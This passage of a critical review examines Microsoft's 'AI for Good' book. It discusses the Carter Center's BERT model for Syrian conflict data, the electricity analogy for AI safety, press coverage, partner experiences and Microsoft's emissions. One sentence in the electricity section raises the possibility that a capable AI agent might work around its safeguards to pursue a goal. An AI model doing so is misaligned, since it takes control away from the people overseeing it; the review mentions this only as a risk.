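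How researchers split data into training and test sets also matters. Studies of wildlife cameras used to report precision and recall above 90%, but they had trained and tested their models on pictures from the same cameras. Performance was much worse at new locations, and worse still in new ecosystems. The xBD images, which the lab used for its earthquake model, have the same flaw. Every disaster appears in both sets, although the next disaster will probably strike somewhere else.

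The book advises choosing a model that the project can afford. When researchers mapped land cover across the United States from 55 terabytes of aerial images, a larger, state-of-the-art model would have raised the cost of the final run by about 270% for a tiny gain in accuracy, so they used the cheaper one. Another good reason to avoid expensive or complicated models is that partners with little money have to keep them running after the lab leaves.

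People can also make up for a shortage of labels. In the project on Indian solar farms, which became a chapter of the book, the team started with 72 known locations, each marked only as a point. It first trained a network to group pixels by colour, which requires no labels, and then corrected the network interactively until it could pick out solar farms. The network's rough output was good enough to train a second model. Analysts at the partner organisation checked that model's results and confirmed 1,422 solar installations.

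Impact is the hardest of the four. Kshirsagar and colleagues admit that the field has produced many more press releases and promising papers than working systems. They leave the partner to define a good outcome, and suggest measuring both the immediate effect on the partner's work, such as hours saved, and the eventual effect on its mission. They also recommend telling partners how much time a model saves instead of quoting its technical scores. Lavista Ferres told GeekWire that the lab has an impact only if people use its models in their regular work.

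### The Carter Center and the war in Syria

His example of a model in production was the lab's work for the Carter Center, the peace and health organisation that former US president Jimmy Carter and Rosalynn Carter founded. The Center has monitored the Syrian war since 2013, and its reports go to the United Nations, the European Union and aid groups. At first its staff collected incidents themselves from social media, activist websites and local partners, about 400 a week in 2015.

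That became too expensive, so in 2018 the Center switched to data from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which uses different categories. *ECO* (Trivedi, Keator and colleagues), the research paper behind chapter 20, reports that someone then had to spend about four hours a week converting each new batch.

The team adapted BERT, an earlier kind of language model, to do the conversion, using 8,942 labelled events, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The model estimates a separate probability for each category, rather than choosing one as an ordinary classifier does, so it can label the same event as both a clash and shelling. This was useful because, of 270 events that ACLED had labelled as clashes and the model flagged as doubtful, 105 also involved shelling.

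Dodhia and Scholtens, in *Monitoring the Syrian War with Natural Language Processing*, as chapter 20 is called, report an accuracy of 96% on test data and 90% on "out-of-sample" data. Both figures match the research paper's, where they need some qualification:

- The Center uses 13 incident types, but the team trained the model on only three: shelling, clashes and strategic developments.
- Of the 57,253 out-of-sample events, only the 31,393 from 2017 were certainly new to the model. The rest came from the same two years as the training data.
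- The model labelled 4,388 air and drone attacks as shelling with high confidence. Trivedi and colleagues point out that many of the reports also mention shells, so some of these labels may be correct, but roughly 3,000 of the reports don't contain the word.

Confusing an air strike with shelling in Syria is a serious error because it can obscure who was responsible. Many armed groups there had artillery, but few had aircraft. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) makes a similar argument about Nigeria and Cameroon, where wrongly blaming non-state groups for violence can make a government crackdown look justified. An analyst at the Center could catch such mistakes by checking ACLED's original label.

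The amount of time saved is also unclear. Kshirsagar and colleagues write that automation would save "thousands of hours" of analysts' work, but at four hours a week it would take almost five years to save even one thousand. The larger figure may include time spent reading and sorting the original reports.

In 2024 Lavista Ferres told GeekWire that the Center had "all of this in production". In 2025 the Paris Peace Forum's *Text Processing for Mine Action* described a new pilot, in which the Center and the lab were testing a GPT model that would "greatly reduce the manual classification of events". One of the book's examples had therefore started to look dated within a year, since either the earlier model had left a lot of manual work or the Center had stopped relying on it.

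The Carter Center estimates that the war in Syria involved well over a million explosive munitions, some of which failed to go off and still endanger civilians and farmland. According to *Using Conflict Data to Help Demining Efforts in Syria*, the Center now also uses the conflict records to identify communities that probably have many unexploded weapons, and passes the information to the organisations that plan to clear them.

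## The argument for using AI on social problems, and how it was received

The Carter Center found a second use for its records of the Syrian war, and the editors hope that readers will find new uses for the lab's methods in much the same way. In "A Call to Action", one of the book's opening essays, Lavista Ferres writes that he wants to inspire people with examples rather than teach them the fundamentals of AI. Microsoft's page for the book reproduces part of the essay. Together with the interviews, it gives an argument in four steps:

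1. The tools and the data now exist. A smartphone has more computing power than the machines that sent astronauts to the moon, so "We no longer have excuses."
2. The people who know how to use the tools mostly work on other things. Lavista Ferres told Pavicevic that the majority of AI experts are in finance or technology, and Weeks complained to the Fulbrighter Network that most data scientists try to generate more clicks on websites.
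3. Charities and public agencies understand their own problems very well, but often don't know enough about AI to see where it could help.
4. Examples can show them, even examples from unrelated fields.

The research on sudden infant death syndrome that led to the lab supports the point about data. Evans (2024), in *Juan M. Lavista Ferres on the power of AI for good*, tells how a Microsoft colleague who had lost a child to the syndrome was climbing Kilimanjaro to raise money for research. Lavista Ferres and some colleagues instead analysed a dataset of American infant births and deaths that anyone could have used. It included tens of thousands of cases, and they found new links with risk factors. Weeks adds that many newer sources now exist, such as satellites, remote sensors, wildlife cameras and genomics.

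But "no excuses" goes too far. The book itself says governments and other organisations often can't attract or keep AI experts, and a charity that can't hire a data scientist has a good excuse. Lavista Ferres told Semafor that demand for AI experts had exploded since ChatGPT, which presumably makes them even harder for charities to afford. He hopes doctors and other professionals will learn AI as part of their training. Tools that need no programming, like the lab's disaster platform, also help organisations without AI experts.

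Weeks's answer to the shortage is collaboration. He says each project taught the lab that no company, even one as large as Microsoft, can solve these problems alone, and that public and private organisations have to combine their expertise. He also says that if the lab can succeed, so can others. That doesn't easily follow, because few others have a staff of data scientists and a cloud computing company behind them.

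### From beluga whales to cluster munitions

Lavista Ferres's favourite illustration of how examples work comes from a project in which the lab and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration used AI to detect beluga whales in recordings from underwater sensors. The lab described the project to an organisation that was helping people in Syria and collecting evidence of war crimes. The organisation asked whether something similar could detect cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Lavista Ferres told Pavicevic that it could, as long as the weapon has a distinctive sound, and that many do.

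He called the two tasks "basically the same problem" from an AI perspective. He is right about the method. These models usually turn a recording into a picture, with time on one axis and pitch on the other, and learn to recognise the pattern a particular sound makes. The same type of network can therefore work for whale calls or explosions.

A weapon detector needs different training data from a whale detector. Somebody has to label recordings of the weapons, and the background noise is different. Kshirsagar and colleagues advise anyone testing a whale detector to allow for ship generators, mining, aircraft and the effect of the seasons on waves, whereas a weapon detector has to cope with gunfire, shouting and wind.

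Even a very good detector couldn't establish a war crime by itself. A recording could help show that someone had used cluster munitions, but investigators would still need to find out who fired them and at what. The Geneva Conventions, which Lavista Ferres described as restricting the weapons, don't ban them by name. A separate 2008 treaty does, but Syria had not joined it during the war.

Pavicevic and GeekWire both tell the story, but neither reports how well the detector worked or whether anyone used its results as evidence. The story is good evidence that an example from one field can give people in another an idea, but not that the idea helped anyone in Syria.

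Teaching with examples of AI may also lead people to look for problems that fit a model that impressed them, and to pay less attention to remedies that don't need one.

### The comparison with electricity

Lavista Ferres writes in the book that AI's potential reminds him of electricity, which over 700 million people still lack 150 years after its invention. He told Pavicevic that intelligence is spread about equally around the world but opportunity is not. People need electricity, and then affordable internet access, before they can use AI. The comparison is a sensible warning that a useful technology can take a very long time to reach everyone, and it weakens the claim that everyone already has access to the tools.

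He uses electricity to make a more debatable point about safety, based on the dispute over alternating and direct current in the 1880s. The power that a line delivers is its voltage times its current, but the power it loses as heat depends on the square of the current:

heat loss = current² × resistance

A line at ten times the voltage delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much heat. Engineers could easily raise and lower the voltage of alternating current with transformers, which they couldn't do with direct current at the time. High voltage let alternating current supply whole cities but also made it deadly.

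Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, warned the public about the danger of alternating current, and his side of the dispute electrocuted dogs to prove it. (Pavicevic's article mistakenly calls Edison the biggest promoter of alternating current, though the same sentence also calls him an opponent of it.) Lavista Ferres thinks Edison was right about the risk but failed to imagine that people could work together to reduce it. He expects people to do the same with AI, which he calls "just one more" technology.

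The comparison does support the modest conclusion that a dangerous technology can still be worth having if people build good safeguards. The same property may even make a technology both dangerous and useful. For example, a model that finds buildings in satellite images could help a rescue team or an artillery unit. Lavista Ferres readily accepts that any technology can be a tool or a weapon.

But the comparison with electricity is only reassuring if AI's risks are like electric shocks. A shock is immediate and its cause is usually obvious, so engineers could learn from accidents. A biased loan model could turn people away for years before anyone noticed. Fuses and insulation prevent accidents, but they don't stop people who intend harm. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was so good at finding security flaws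 that, before its public release, the company let major technology firms use it to patch their software. Unlike a wire, a more capable AI agent might also work around its safeguards to pursue a goal.

Lavista Ferres told Semafor that he tries to stay away from conversations about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He objects that people define it through tests such as whether a robot could come to your house and assemble IKEA furniture, which he says he would fail himself. He would rather discuss the problems that existing tools can solve. This is reasonable for someone who builds models to find poultry barns, but his prediction that society will make AI safe is about AI as a whole, so it has to cover more general systems too.

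He also told Pavicevic that "Society always does the right thing, even if sometimes it takes some time". The claim has no time limit, so it is almost impossible to disprove. Even leaded petrol fits it, though doctors warned about it in the 1920s and it poisoned people for about a century before the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Electricity became safe because people wrote wiring codes and inspectors and insurers enforced them, and warnings like Edison's were probably part of the reason they did.

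### Interviews, an excerpt and reader ratings

Most of the press coverage consisted of interviews with Lavista Ferres around the time of publication, so most of its content is what he said rather than what the journalists thought of the book or its subject.

| Source | Format | Their own judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semafor | Interview | Not a dry read, and useful to companies as well as charities |
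| GeekWire | Podcast and article | A "clear-eyed and practical look at the risks and limitations" |
| Evans, for Devex | Podcast and article | The book and the lab show AI's enormous power to improve the world |
| Pavicevic, for Impakter | Interview | Unique insights into AI's exciting potential |
| Gordon, for *Nonprofit Quarterly* | Interview | The case studies show AI's potential to transform the world |
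| Live Science | Excerpt | AI "might actually save" the world |

GeekWire's praise is the most informative of these because it addresses how the book treats its subject, not just what AI can do. It fits the subheadings of chapter 2 better than it fits the interviews. Semafor and Pavicevic both published Lavista Ferres's claim about the retinopathy model's accuracy without questioning it.

Gordon was the most critical interviewer. She opened by pointing out that people have used AI for surveillance and violence against vulnerable communities, and that biased models have worsened inequalities in health care. Her first question was about algorithmic bias. By contrast, Lavista Ferres told GeekWire that the broad majority of AI's uses have significantly helped society.

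The Live Science judgement comes from the site's headline. In the more restrained excerpt below it, Lavista Ferres and Weeks write that language models are not a panacea and don't really understand anything.

A limited search of library, trade and academic journals found no reviews of the book. The Living Library, a website that lists new publications, only reprints the publisher's description. Ethics Unwrapped published an unfavourable review of a different book called *AI for Good*, by Tyrangiel.

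Ordinary readers have been mildly positive. As of March 2026, the book had 38 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of 3.6 out of five stars (five ratings of five stars, 15 of four, 16 of three and two of two). Six people had written comments. One thought the book was very clear about AI's limitations, but had realised too late that it wasn't for newcomers and that all the projects were Microsoft's. Another compared the case studies to a series of academic papers and recommended dipping into their summaries and lessons. A third found the book a boring, random assortment. Six comments are very few, but several of them support Lavista Ferres's own view that he should have made the book more accessible.

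### What Microsoft and the publisher gain

The editors are giving away their royalties, so they don't profit directly from sales. Microsoft has more to gain, because it sells AI and the cloud computing that AI runs on. In his endorsement on Microsoft's promotional page, Brad Smith claims that AI offers more potential for human good than any earlier invention, a much larger claim than 27 case studies could support.

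Microsoft also uses the book to address its customers. Its summary of the WorkLab podcast presents the lab's experience as a source of lessons for business leaders. Lavista Ferres said on the podcast that charities need AI for the same reasons as everyone else, including reviewing documents, writing emails and applying for grants. He may well be right, and his wife's non-profit school uses AI this way, but Microsoft sells software for those tasks.

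In its sales description of the book, Wiley promises examples of how AI can "better analyze data without human bias". This contradicts one of the main lessons of chapter 2, that models learn the biases in their data.

### Who decides what counts as good?

Most criticism of AI for good is about the field as a whole, not this book. Kshirsagar and colleagues summarise the main objections: models trained on limited data are biased, projects distract from the root causes of social problems, and technologists are paternalistic towards the people they want to help. They write that much of the discussion is about how hard it is to define "good".

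In *Promises, Paradoxes, and Perils*, a report for a project funded by Italy's foreign ministry, Salaj argues that AI is never neutral, because it reflects the values and interests of those who build and own it. Salaj points out that progress towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals has gone backwards in recent years despite rapid advances in AI. This suggests that better technology isn't enough, but it doesn't show that AI failed, since wars and the pandemic did a lot of the damage and progress might have been even worse without AI. Salaj doesn't reject AI altogether, and praises Climate TRACE, which uses machine learning to monitor greenhouse gas emissions.

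The objection about root causes applies to some of the book's projects more than others. A map of poultry farms gives regulators information they lack, but it can't make them enforce the law. After an earthquake, though, rescuers urgently need to find the damaged buildings, no matter why they were badly built.

The best evidence on how partner organisations see such projects comes from *Come to us first*, by Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024). They contacted 50 organisations that had worked on AI projects for social good, and 14 replied. Through these replies and some further contacts, they interviewed 16 people between August and October 2023, for about an hour each. The interviews covered 14 projects in fields such as farming, health and refugee aid.

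Only two of the 14 projects had reached deployment, although many interviewees had expected a working product. One interviewee's organisation had sent several ideas to a technology company offering grants, and the company chose one that wasn't the organisation's priority. A student team then spent three months building a language model to analyse policy documents and published a paper about it, but the funding ended and the organisation never used the model. Another interviewee described building a data platform for humanitarian aid around the donor's wishes, and warned that people in the field may not want the result.

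Even so, many interviewees valued what they had gained, such as new contacts or a chance to learn. Some organisations also hoped that a famous partner would help them win grants. In future, they wanted to take part from the start, share leadership throughout, and have someone train the people who would use the system.

The sample was small and some of the projects were still running, so the deployment figure isn't a failure rate for the field. Lin and colleagues think their sample probably leaned towards well-publicised projects, which may have had more money or better results than most. They also kept the interviews anonymous, so their findings aren't a verdict on Microsoft.

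According to Kshirsagar and colleagues, the lab's partner organisations define what counts as "good". This is better than having data scientists decide what a refugee agency needs, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In Lin and colleagues' example, the organisation also defined its own goals, and the company then decided which of them to pursue. Microsoft's lab has limited staff, so it must also choose among requests. Partners also don't always speak for the people they serve. A disaster agency and the families in a damaged city, for example, may have different priorities.

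The complaint about short projects also fits the lab's own description of its work. Kshirsagar and colleagues write that collaborations are typically short-term or phased, that the team usually can't improve a model with new data because the projects are one-offs, and that the technical team often doesn't see what its work achieved in the field. They recommend staying in touch with the partner afterwards and helping it learn to retrain the model.

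### Failures and energy use

Nothing obliged the editors to include a project that a partner had abandoned, though the lab's staff have reported failures honestly in general terms. The projects they chose also have weaknesses that are easier to see in the research papers than in the book, such as the retinopathy model's many false alarms. The lab could settle much of the doubt by publishing a list of all its projects and noting which ones partners still use after a year or two.

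AI's energy use is another subject in which Microsoft has a stake. No heading in the book's table of contents mentions it, though a chapter may still discuss it. The lab's staff knew of the problem. In 2021, Kshirsagar and colleagues wrote that the most advanced models have large carbon footprints, and suggested choosing data centres that run mostly on renewable power.

The issue has grown since the book came out. Microsoft's emissions rose from 16.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in the 2024 financial year to 20.3 million in 2025, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). In *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), Smith, who wrote the book's foreword, and Nakagawa blame this 25% rise mainly on new data centres and on a decision to stop buying some renewable energy certificates, which had lowered the reported total without adding new clean power. Emissions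 at Google and Amazon have also climbed, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026).

The certificates strongly affect the 25% figure. Reported emissions from the electricity Microsoft buys rose about tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while its electricity use rose by only 24%. That category accounts for about 60% of the total increase, so the 25% figure overstates how much the company's actual emissions grew from the previous year. By the same reasoning, the earlier totals understated its emissions.

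The lab's own projects are probably a tiny part of this. Assuming the cloud machine that searched the country for poultry barns drew one kilowatt, it used 60 kilowatt-hours in two and a half days, about as much as an average American home uses in two days. It would be unreasonable to object to the poultry map on those grounds, but the objection has more force against the book's wider case for AI, which includes large language models that hundreds of millions of people use. Each case study could easily have included a line on the computing time it needed, as Robinson and colleagues did in their paper on the barns.
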